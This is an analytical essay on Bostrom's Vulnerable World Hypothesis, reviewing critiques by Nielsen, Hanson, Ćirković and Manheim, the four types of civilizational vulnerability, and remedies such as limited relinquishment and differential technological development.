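A long safe record is thus good evidence that the next invention will be safe, but poor evidence that all future inventions will be if there are many more of them than there were in the past. The model also assumes that later inventions are no more dangerous than earlier ones, which favors the optimistic view.

In 2002 Bostrom had discounted humanity's survival as evidence because nobody can observe their own species' extinction. This problem matters much less for the 2019 hypothesis. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave the other 85 per cent to record it, so the absence of such a record is evidence that black balls were rare among the technologies people have invented so far.

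Some individual peoples have fared worse than humanity as a whole. In his notes, Bostrom mentioned the Easter Islanders and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde, who, according to Jared Diamond, cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. He also suggested that the European inventions that enabled ocean travel and distant conquest were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had not drawn it themselves.

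Another reason for optimism is that if there were a very easy way to destroy the world, natural processes would already have done so by accident. People have used this argument against "ice-nine", a fictional form of ice that turns all the water it touches into more of itself. If it could form easily, it already would have. Nielsen accepts that the argument has some force but points out that random processes have produced only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible arrangements of water molecules, while a person who understands water can search for the dangerous ones directly. The argument is therefore much less reassuring about designed weapons than about natural accidents.

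In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see any data series showing that small groups and individuals were becoming able to do more harm. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who found that the theoretical lethality of weapons had risen extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but that the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. One reader replied that lethality per dollar reflects the builder's costs, which are irrelevant to someone who steals the weapon.

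The missing trend is evidence against the idea that individuals are steadily becoming more dangerous, but it is weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, because a black ball could increase the danger suddenly. In Bostrom's counterfactual, a graph of the damage one person could do would have looked flat in 1932. Hanson also warned against basing policy on very unlikely but extreme scenarios, because equally extreme ones may support the opposite policy. That warning is fair, and Bostrom himself said that one would have to combine his analysis with other considerations before drawing definite policy conclusions.

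### Whether anything could refute the hypothesis

If civilization survives another ten thousand years without devastation, a defender of the hypothesis can say that the black ball is still in the urn, that technological development stopped, or that civilization sufficiently left the default condition. The last reply causes the most trouble, because Bostrom gave no measure of "sufficiently". If survival counts as proof that a world has sufficiently left the condition, the hypothesis is true by definition.

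One can avoid this by judging policing, governance and motives separately from the outcome. If a civilization at technological maturity still had plenty of crime, quarrelling independent states and the usual mixture of motives, yet had not been devastated for a very long time, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. But nobody could collect this evidence in time to decide what to do now.

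In the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, the author and a commenter disagreed about the phrase "by default". The author argued that cheap vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered pandemic without mass surveillance. The commenter answered that a black ball devastates civilization by default, so assuming one already means assuming that protective equipment won't be enough. The author replied that this would make it trivially true that surveillance is needed. The commenter is right about the definition, but a definition can't show that a pathogen could outrun every affordable protection, which is a question for biologists.

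### Friendly and vulnerable worlds

Nielsen proposed the "Friendly World Hypothesis" as a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if they stay in the semi-anarchic default condition. He did not intend it as a strict negation and sees a continuum of positions between the two. Both can be true. If technology will almost certainly kill a fifth of humanity but won't end civilization, the world is vulnerable by Bostrom's threshold and friendly by Nielsen's definition.

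Bostrom thinks many technology enthusiasts assume, without defending the idea, that the world is friendly. He implicitly assumed this for most of his life, and he believed that scientists should pursue basic research aggressively, with restrictions only on obviously harmful applications. Taking seriously the possibility that the world is not friendly has led him to doubt that this principle should hold forever.

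Nielsen described a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands to show that a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. A thin layer of magnesium oxide protects each grain of sand. Fire is almost unknown there because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But someone with a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the sand. Magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide, which would supply more oxygen, and the fire would spread across the planet. The idea of such a fire would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they understood a good deal of chemistry, and then starting one would be trivial. Nielsen did only basic checks on the chemistry.

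This example improves on "easy nukes" because it doesn't change the laws of physics, but it still doesn't show that Earth is such a planet. Nielsen accepts that the hypothesis isn't testable in the usual sense, because even a cheap invention that wiped everyone out wouldn't prove that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. But he thinks evidence can make the hypothesis more or less plausible. Fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons were all hard to predict from what people knew beforehand, which he takes as a reason for caution. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.

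Nielsen also argues that a technology is dangerous only in relation to its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and building laws. The danger of a new virus depends partly on the immune systems of its hosts. The hypothesis is therefore about whether civilization will pass through some dangerous *combination* of technologies, which the colours of individual balls can't represent.

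### Whether inventions are independent draws

In the simplest version of the urn, each ball's colour is a complete surprise and has nothing to do with the others. Bostrom recognized that differential technological development makes no sense in such an urn, because nobody can choose to draw the protective balls first. He therefore suggested several repairs:

- The balls have different textures, which are correlated with their colours, so a person gets some clue before drawing.
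- Strings or elastic bands connect some balls, so that pulling out one drags others along.
- The urn is shaped like a tube, because some technologies have to come before others. No society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes.
- Many people reach in at once, jostling one another for gold, glory and citations.

The textures make limited relinquishment possible, but the strings mean that giving up one dangerous technology may require giving up useful ones attached to it, and the crowd makes relinquishment hard to enforce. None of these refinements to the metaphor lets one ball change the colour of another, although Bostrom's account of how vulnerabilities close implies that this can happen. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, an online discussion of the working paper, one reader proposed adding it. In this version, white balls such as medical advances would lighten the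 dark balls still in the urn, and drawing more balls would not inevitably lead to disaster. Another reader objected that all technologies are gray. That is compatible with the hypothesis, because gray technologies can be deadly in combination, and Bostrom's precise version refers to a set of capabilities.

The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* uses such antidotes to argue that people should draw faster. Suppose every black ball has at least one antidote of its own. The antidote to "easy nukes" might be an explosion-resistant building material, or transport good enough for people to live far apart. If people draw several balls at once, they may get a black ball and its antidote together, which can't happen when they draw one at a time.

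This is correct, but the effect is small. If an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and one antidote, someone who draws one ball at a time gets the antidote before the black ball half the time. Drawing ten at a time raises the chance of getting it before the black ball or in the same handful to about 55 per cent.

The essay's argument about speed is stronger. In the earlier gap model, with its 1 per cent monthly risk, doubling the speed of all research would halve a 60-month gap and cut the total risk from 45 per cent to 26 per cent. But a commenter pointed out that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. If manufacturing and installing the protection takes 24 of the 60 months, and only the research speeds up, the gap shrinks to 42 months and the total risk falls to 34 per cent.

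The author replied that an antidote should by definition be powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball if both appear together. This saves the argument by assuming a great deal about what engineers will be able to build. Faster research would shorten temporary periods of danger, but if Bostrom is right that some vulnerabilities may be permanent, it would also bring those on sooner.

### Looking into the urn

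Ćirković makes the strongest published objection to the urn picture. He says that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random, and that the phrase "technological development continues" is ambiguous because development can continue with or without direction. If the danger comes from a disorderly process of innovation, he argues, it makes more sense to direct that process than to wait for threatening inventions and then police their use. He would have researchers identify the black balls before they are drawn and leave them in the urn.

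Ćirković's method is to map possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show what a player must invent before other inventions become available. Repairing a car seems hopeless to a driver who knows nothing about engines, but a mechanic has a mental map of what each part does and which parts are likely to fail. Ćirković thinks technology can be mapped in the same way because engineers develop it in steps that they can explain and justify. Forecasters already have methods that rank technologies by several conflicting criteria and allow for imprecise information, and researchers have applied one to the aerospace industry.

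Ćirković anticipates the objection that the map would be too complex, and that a technology nobody has predicted must have only a tenuous connection to existing knowledge. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars, and Orville Wright thought no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković admits that such examples don't show that the mapping problem is solvable, but he puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. That seems too convenient, since a mechanic learns from thousands of cars that have broken down, but nobody has seen a civilization break down in this way.

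Bostrom's textured balls partly answer the charge of randomness, because they let people recognize some dangers in advance. Ćirković faces a more serious difficulty, because scientific ideas are also balls in Bostrom's urn. To mark "easy nukes" on the map, researchers would have to know that metal, glass and a battery are enough, and by then they would have drawn the ball. Even a vague entry could be an information hazard. Ćirković himself notes that H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which predicted nuclear warfare, inspired Szilard. Nielsen similarly fears that naming a dangerous technology may be almost enough to bring it about, and suggests that early warnings about AI inspired some founders of today's leading AI companies. Mapping is safer for technologies that need rare materials or large facilities, because knowing that they are possible doesn't give a reader the means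 to build them.

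## Four types of civilizational vulnerability

An invention can devastate civilization because a few people want to misuse it (type 1), because governments gain by using it (type 2a), because billions of people each use it a little (type 2b), or because nobody realized it was dangerous (type 0). Bostrom distinguished these four types of vulnerability in the 2019 paper because anyone who wants to prevent the disaster has to know which one is the problem.

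### Type-1: mass destruction becomes easy

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few actors in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely under the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes", the bomb made from metal, glass and a battery.

How easy the technology has to be depends on how much harm each use does. Bostrom compares three variations:

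- **Very easy nukes:** Any halfwit can make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. This definitely qualifies.
- **Moderately easy nukes:** Five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. This might not quite qualify, because the great majority of cities could escape destruction, although well-funded terrorists would become much more dangerous.
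- **Moderately easy bio-doom:** The same five people work for the same year, but they produce a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. This qualifies, and Bostrom expects that someone would probably destroy civilization within a few years.

The nuclear team and the biological team put in the same effort, so the two cases differ only in the damage per attack. The world has a Type-1 vulnerability if it is extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm. As evidence that some group would try, Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, have already sought nuclear and biological weapons. Aum had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attack failed, which shows how much the world relies on such weapons being hard to make.

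Moderate harm can be enough because the attackers don't have to coordinate. Even if an average person could build hydrogen bombs, it would be very hard for them to take hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But hundreds of people who have never met could each destroy one city. After the first attack, everyone would also know it could be done.

### The apocalyptic residual in numbers

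Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. These people are dangerous only if they can get the weapon and make it work, so the expected number of successful attacks is 8,000 times the share of them with access times the chance that an attempt succeeds. The table uses made-up values and assumes that everyone in the residual who has access tries once.

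| Share of people with access | Members of the residual with access | Attacks if 1% succeed | Attacks if 10% succeed | Attacks if 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8,000 | 80 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 800 | 8 | 80 | 400 |
| 1% | 80 | 0.8 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the population is 1.2 billion deaths. If each attack kills a million people, reaching the threshold takes 1,200 attacks, and only the top right-hand case in the table reaches that number. If a single release of a pathogen kills two billion people, one success is enough. Even in the bottom right-hand case, where only one person in 10,000 has access, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent.

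"Easy nukes" looks less clear-cut on these figures than Bostrom suggests. If each bomb killed 100,000 people, about as many as each of the bombs of 1945, 8,000 successful attacks would kill 800 million, or 10 per cent of humanity. Reaching 15 per cent would require a larger residual, repeated attacks by its members, or many more deaths from the famine and disorder that followed. The last is quite likely, and the attacks might also meet Bostrom's economic threshold.

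The figure of one in a million is a guess. In its support, Bostrom cites the diversity of human character, which leads him to expect that some fraction of people would choose any act, however immoral or self-defeating, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. This is believable, but hardly anyone has ever been able to destroy a city alone, so nobody has been able to count how many would. If the true figure is one in ten million, every number of attacks in the table should be ten times smaller.

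The calculation also assumes that people with access are no more or less destructive than everyone else. Laboratories may lower the risk by screening their staff, but screening is imperfect. Airlines check their pilots' health, yet in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

Ćirković objects that Bostrom pays little attention to who these people are and how they came to be that way. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. If he is right, surveillance that drifts towards totalitarianism could produce more of the people it is supposed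 to catch. If the residual doubled to 16,000, the police would have to stop half of all attacks just to get back to the original number.

A novel can't show how common this reaction is, and this one contains a counterexample. Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of ecological ideology, not tyranny. But Ćirković is right that the residual has no fixed size, and a calculation that holds it constant may be badly wrong about the effects of a policy that makes people angrier.

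Ćirković also suspects that even a Type-1 attack would require some minimum number of people working together. This is true of Bostrom's five-person teams, which are less threatening than the table implies because people with such rare motives would have to find and trust one another. But with "easy nukes", one person is enough by assumption.

### Type-2a: powerful actors gain by striking

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so under the default condition. This kind of vulnerability can make the world more dangerous even if destruction doesn't get any easier.

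Bostrom's example comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union built up arsenals that peaked at 70,000 warheads in 1986. Many nuclear strategists believe that the situation became more stable by the mid-1960s, when both countries had a reasonably secure *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Before then, American war planners had been much more inclined to strike the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis.

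Missile submarines were especially important because an attacker could not expect to find and sink them all at the start of a war. The alternatives had drawbacks. The United States briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air at all times, which was very expensive and made accidents more likely. Either country could also build enough hardened missile silos for some to survive an attack, but an arsenal that large might be able to destroy the other country's weapons in a first strike. Fear of such a strike could lead the other country to attack first.

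In "safe first strike", Bostrom imagines a world where submarines are easy to track and nuclear weapons are more fragile than in reality, so one explosion destroys others over a much wider area. Missile launches are also so hard to detect that a country can't fire back before the missiles land. Whoever strikes first destroys the other side and survives, or at least expects to survive, relatively unscathed.

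This could cause a war that neither side wants. Suppose a country loses 100 if it suffers a first strike, 10 if it launches one, and nothing if there is peace. If it thinks its rival will strike with probability *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking is better once *p* exceeds 10 per cent. If retaliation raises the loss from striking first to 95, the country should wait unless *p* exceeds 95 per cent. When the loss from striking first is small, each government also has more reason to expect an attack, because it knows its rival is making the same calculation.

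Bostrom adds that the aggressor could be wrong to think itself safe. War planners of the time largely ignored nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Even without nuclear winter, fallout and a worldwide depression would harm the country that struck first.

Technology could also make aggression more profitable. New manufacturing methods might raise the value of raw materials, or rapid population growth might raise the value of farmland. Some scholars of international relations think that conquest has become much less profitable in the post-industrial era, and that this has greatly helped to keep the peace. If they are right, an invention that made conquest profitable again could lead to more wars.

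Experts disagree about how close the real Cold War came to disaster. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the probability was always very low.

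The submarines may not have been as safe as people believed, either. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a time when the United States could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. The United States never used this advantage, so an opportunity to strike doesn't automatically lead to war, though the Soviet Union also had land-based missiles. Bostrom cites research suggesting that better sensors, drones and artificial intelligence are now weakening nuclear deterrence again, especially for countries with small arsenals.

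### Type-2b: many small harms add up

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilization.

Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". When he wrote, typical forecasts put warming by 2100 at 3 to 4.5 °C without significant emissions cuts. He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that people faced a rise of 15 or 20 °C. Fossil fuels could also have been cheaper and more abundant, and clean energy harder to develop. Or the gases could have built up for years without noticeable harm before temperatures suddenly shot up. For the threat to be civilizational, he thinks one may also have to assume that geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate, wouldn't work.

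Bostrom acknowledges in a note that if the climate had been as sensitive to carbon dioxide as in his example, human civilization would probably never have arisen, because the concentration during the Cambrian period was about ten times what it is now. He suggests a more realistic case based on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments have phased out. CFCs are also very potent greenhouse gases, and they don't occur in significant quantities in nature, so the history of life is no evidence that their effects would be mild. Industry might have needed far more of them, and the warming might have been severe but delayed.

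People would carry on because each bears very little of the damage they cause. Suppose that four billion people each gain $100 from using some product, and that together they cause $60 trillion in damage, roughly half of world GDP. Each user causes $15,000 of damage, but it is spread over eight billion people, so the user bears only about two ten-thousandths of a cent of it. Each person therefore gains by using the product, even though the total gain is only $400 billion.

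Both kinds of Type-2 vulnerability depend on incentives that appeal to ordinary people and governments. There would be no climate problem if only one in a million potential drivers chose to drive, and a handful of states with nuclear weapons would be much less alarming if only one state in a million would ever want to strike first. In a Type-1 vulnerability, one willing person in a million can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

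Bostrom also gives a non-environmental example, a "runaway mob" that kills everyone it meets who refuses to join. Joining is the safest choice for each person, but each new member makes the mob more dangerous. He suggests that an invention in finance or cryptography might help criminal organizations grow in a similar way.

### Type-0: a hidden danger

Bostrom introduced his last type with two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that an atomic bomb would create temperatures never before seen on Earth. He feared that the heat might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the laboratory at Los Alamos, informed his superior and ordered further calculations.

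According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the physicist Hans Bethe never believed in the danger and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin then calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite, even on very generous estimates of the bomb's temperature. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, confirmed their conclusion. In their written report, which Bostrom dates to 1946, they were less than completely confident and ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment.

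The three-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth, which popular accounts often say the physicists accepted, is poor evidence of what the people who did the calculations believed. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the figure from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton and reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher. In an interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Compton had not seen Konopinski's much better calculations, and that it was "absolutely clear" before the test that nothing of the kind would happen.

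The other episode is the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, in which the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of lithium fuel. By Bostrom's account, the scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15. (Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the prediction at 6 to 7 megatons and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* at 5 to 6.) The scientists had assumed that only one form of lithium, lithium-6, would contribute to the reaction. It made up 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel, according to Brookings, and the other form, lithium-7, contributed even more energy. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

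Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about igniting the atmosphere. In the alternative, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", the air can catch fire, the physicists overlook this as easily as they overlooked the lithium-7, and all life on Earth ends in 1945. The comparison is a fair warning about expert confidence, but the two calculations had different purposes. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted an accurate prediction, whereas Teller and his colleagues deliberately made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Only an error larger than this safety margin could have been fatal.

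A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology whose hidden risk makes inadvertent devastation the default outcome of discovering it. "Castle Bravissimo" seems to fit, but Bostrom shows that it might not. Suppose the physicists had found a 1 per cent chance of ignition and needed ten more years to settle the matter. With 2.3 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 23 million expected deaths. The Americans would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't, and might have gone ahead for that reason. The disaster would then have been an accident that rivalry made more likely, which puts it under Type-2a.

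Bostrom distinguishes the two by their cause, which is bad luck for a Type-0 disaster and a failure to coordinate for a Type-2a disaster. The vulnerability is Type-0 if the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been able to coordinate properly, because they mistakenly believed the benefits outweighed the harms.

Bostrom offers "surprising strangelets" as a cleaner example. In this scenario, a particle accelerator produces strangelets, a hypothetical form of nuclear matter, which convert the ordinary matter around them into more strange matter until they have destroyed the planet. Hardly anyone needs to run such an experiment before a rival does, so fear does not drive it. Physicists consider the danger negligible. In 2002 Bostrom reported that their most reassuring argument was that cosmic rays have always collided at much higher energies than accelerators reach, but he noted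 that something other than energy density might matter.

Bostrom thinks the physicists are far more likely to have made a mistake in their analysis than to suffer a one-in-a-billion accident. Suppose, for illustration, that the analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is really one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

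Even strangelets are an imperfect example. Bostrom says in a note that the officials who fund accelerators may care more about scientific curiosity than taxpayers do, and that countries may compete for prestige. Better coordination might therefore lead to fewer such experiments.

Bostrom also remarks that one could see Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1. "Easy nukes" might take hundreds of malicious people and an engineered pathogen only one, while a Type-0 technology takes none. This is why he numbered it zero. The four types compare as follows:

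| Type | Who acts | Motive | How many are needed | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("easy nukes") | Individuals and small groups in the apocalyptic residual | Hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, curiosity | Between one and several hundred, acting separately | Catching attackers before they act |
| 2a ("safe first strike") | States and other powerful actors | Fear of a rival, or gain | One or a few | An agreement that no state can safely break |
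| 2b ("worse global warming") | Ordinary people and companies | Money, convenience, status | A large share of the population | Rules that apply in every country |
| 0 ("surprising strangelets") | Responsible users of a new technology | The expected benefits | One project, with no ill intent | Finding the danger in time |

### Causes instead of outcomes

In 2002 Bostrom sorted disasters by what they would do to humanity's future. He grouped those that would cause sudden extinction as "bangs", and this class includes counterparts to all four of the later types. His engineered virus would now be Type-1, nuclear war Type-2a, runaway global warming Type-2b, and a disastrous physics experiment Type-0.

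The 2019 scheme classifies vulnerabilities by who would cause the disaster and why. This separates dangers that the 2002 paper grouped together. Its category "deliberate misuse of nanotechnology" included both a malicious person releasing self-copying machines and an arms race between states with nanotechnology. The police might catch the malicious person but could do nothing about the arms race.

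The new scheme also groups dangers that the 2002 paper separated. In one of that paper's "whimpers", competition among digital minds gradually eliminates everything worth valuing. Bostrom classed this separately from runaway warming because it would happen slowly, after humanity had become posthuman. But the cause has the same structure, since each competitor gains a little by giving up something valuable and would lose out by stopping alone.

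Sorting by cause is more useful for deciding what to do, but it doesn't show how bad the disaster would be. A Type-1 attack could kill 15 per cent of humanity or everyone, and only the older scheme separates the two outcomes. The 2019 types also leave out asteroids and natural diseases, because they cover only dangers from technology. Someone setting priorities would need both schemes.

### Technologies that fit several types

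Superintelligence could fall under three of the four types. Bostrom classes a race to build it as Type-2a, because a developer may launch an unsafe system for fear of losing its lead. Even if all the developers ended the race by merging into one careful project, that project could launch a system in the mistaken belief that it was safe, and the disaster would be Type-0. If superintelligence later became so cheap that anyone could build a dangerous system at home, it would be Type-1. A technology's type therefore depends on the situation and can change with it.

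Accidental nuclear war belongs under Type-2a by Bostrom's rule, although it sounds like Type-0, because states that trusted one another would have no reason to keep missiles on alert. Bostrom argued in 2002 that people could in principle use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes, but that in practice it may lead to an arms race and to large arsenals on hair-trigger alert, with a significant risk of accidental war. He added that a state may even gain by deliberately making its own weapons systems risky, since this can make its threats more effective.

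He also mentions a strange case in which several governments together cause the devastation by killing their own citizens. Mass murder would usually harm a ruler by provoking revolts and wrecking the economy, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove both deterrents. Bostrom classes this as Type-2a, though he notes that the same machines would also give rulers less reason to kill by making them more secure and richer.

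The typology poorly covers one kind of case from Bostrom's own work on the unilateralist's curse. Suppose twenty well-meaning laboratories, none of them competing, each decide alone whether to run a harmful experiment. In the earlier example, at least one would go ahead 97 per cent of the time. Nobody wants destruction, so the case isn't Type-1. A majority vote would almost certainly have stopped the experiment, so it isn't Type-0 either. Type-2a comes closest, but its definition requires an incentive to do harm, and the laboratory that goes ahead has only a mistaken belief. Bostrom could fix this by counting such beliefs as incentives, or by adding a type for well-meaning actors who fail to pool their judgement.

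### Fragility as a fifth type

The main published proposal for a further type is Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis*. Manheim suggests that civilization could collapse without drawing a black ball, because useful and mixed inventions may accumulate until society depends on so many connected systems that it becomes fragile. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

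Manheim starts with a system that needs all its parts to work. If its *N* parts fail independently, and part *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ*, the chance that the system fails is 1 − ∏(1 − *Fᵢ*). With 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, this is 63 per cent. A traditional farm depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and distant servers, which it may share with every other farm in the country.

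If each of the 100 parts has an independent backup that is just as reliable, the chance of failure falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. But backups are often less independent than they look. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which the disaster had shut down. Computer processors of different designs turned out to have closely related security flaws because they all used the same technique to run faster.

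Manheim lists three conditions for a collapse on a larger scale:

1. People can't replace the complex systems with simpler ones, perhaps because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have retired.
2. Failures are rare enough that the systems become too complex to maintain or replace before anything goes wrong.
3. A failure spreads from one system to the next, or many systems depend on the same weak point.

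The second condition means that moderate safety measures can backfire. If they prevent most small failures, people get fewer warnings and keep adding complexity, so the eventual failure is larger. Manheim also expects companies to invest too little in resilience, because a bankrupt company does not pay for the damage its failure does to everyone else.

He names three developments that would refute the hypothesis. New technologies might make critical systems more robust as well as more efficient, as some forms of distributed computing do. Resources might become so abundant that making systems robust is easy. Or engineers might become able to find weaknesses before they cause trouble. His evidence that failures spread is good, but the cases he cites, such as the pigment shortage that affected carmakers, are a long way from the end of civilization. He shows that a collapse of this kind is possible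 and gives reasons why the danger might grow, but he does not show that collapse is close to inevitable.

It is also doubtful that fragility needs its own type. Manheim himself compares underinvestment in resilience to Bostrom's climate example. Many companies each save money by choosing efficiency over resilience, and the slight damage from each choice could add up to a devastating effect, which is the definition of Type-2b. Type-2b fits less well if nobody notices the fragility, because even a perfectly coordinated world would then keep building the same systems, as in Type-0. In either case, Manheim is right that stopping terrorists or making people less destructive would not help, since nobody in his scenario intends harm.

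## Giving up technologies and other partial remedies in the 2019 paper

The vulnerable world hypothesis predicts disaster only if technological development continues and the semi-anarchic default condition persists, so Bostrom could derive four possible remedies from its wording:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer contains a large population with the usual human range of them.
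3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom argued that restricting technology and changing people's motives hold only limited promise. He judged them by a demanding standard, which was whether they would give the world a general ability to stabilize itself against whatever technology comes out of the urn. A remedy that falls well short of this standard can still prevent a particular disaster.

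### What can be given up

Bostrom dismissed general relinquishment in a few lines. He had defined technology to include scientific ideas, methods of organizing people and even ideologies, so giving it up would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He thought this was hardly realistic, and that if people did manage it, they would lose so much that the halt would itself be an existential catastrophe, of the kind he had classified in 2013 as "permanent stagnation".

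Bostrom's argument about what would be lost applies only to a permanent halt, and he did not discuss a general pause of, say, twenty years. But a pause would face the same practical obstacle. A world that could stop all invention everywhere would already have the policing and global governance that, in his view, would make it safe to continue inventing.

Bostrom was much more favourable to limited relinquishment, and gave the example of laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is around 90 per cent. The difficulty of enrichment is a large part of the difference between the real world and the "easy nukes" scenario. Bostrom therefore thought it sensible to discourage research into any method that uses less energy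 or a smaller plant, and found it hard to see how slightly cheaper nuclear power could compensate for the danger. He thought the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder and more expensive, though he doubted that anyone could make this happen.

Bostrom's word "discourage" is mild, and he proposed no ban here. He addressed his advice to people who take part in invention, such as researchers, funders, entrepreneurs, regulators and legislators, each of whom can act on it without waiting for the rest of the world to agree. The advice largely avoids his 2002 objection that people get around bans on attractive technologies, but only because it is less demanding than a ban.

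Limited relinquishment also depends on someone recognizing the danger in time. Physicists can foresee what cheaper enrichment would do, but giving up selected technologies does little to prevent surprises like "easy nukes", which are a large part of what the urn represents.

### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

Bostrom repeated the principle of differential technological development in its original form, which emphasizes existential risk, and added that people can also apply it to lesser devastation. The principle then covers many more technologies, including laser enrichment, which could make nuclear war more likely without making extinction likely. It can also give conflicting guidance. A technology might reduce the chance of a billion deaths but increase the chance of a permanent tyranny, and the principle provides no rule for how much of one risk to accept to reduce the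 other.

As in 2014, Bostrom argued that timing matters even if every feasible technology will eventually arrive. If civilization is getting better at handling dangerous inventions, it is better for the worst ones to come later. And even if devastation were unavoidable, many people would prefer it to happen after they and their loved ones had died. He noted an oddity in this last reason, which is that people alive when the disaster struck might wish it had come before they were born, although they would then almost certainly never have existed.

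Bostrom advised people not to work on laser isotope separation, biological weapons, or forms of geoengineering that would let a random individual drastically alter the climate, and to think twice before speeding up enabling technologies such as DNA synthesis machines. He also advised them to promote better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways of detecting secret weapons programmes. He was especially doubtful about amateur genetic engineering, and asked whether benefits like glow-in-the-dark house plants were worth giving so many unaccountable people the ability to misuse it.

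Bostrom argued that a scientist who says somebody else will develop a technology if he doesn't is overlooking his own effect on when it arrives. If his work brings the discovery forward even slightly, it makes a difference, and if it doesn't, he should stop because it wastes time and money. Even a month can matter in the earlier model of the gap between a weapon and its defence. With a 1 per cent risk each month, shortening the gap from 60 months to 59 lowers the total risk by about 0.55 percentage points, or about 44 million expected deaths if the disaster would kill all eight billion people.

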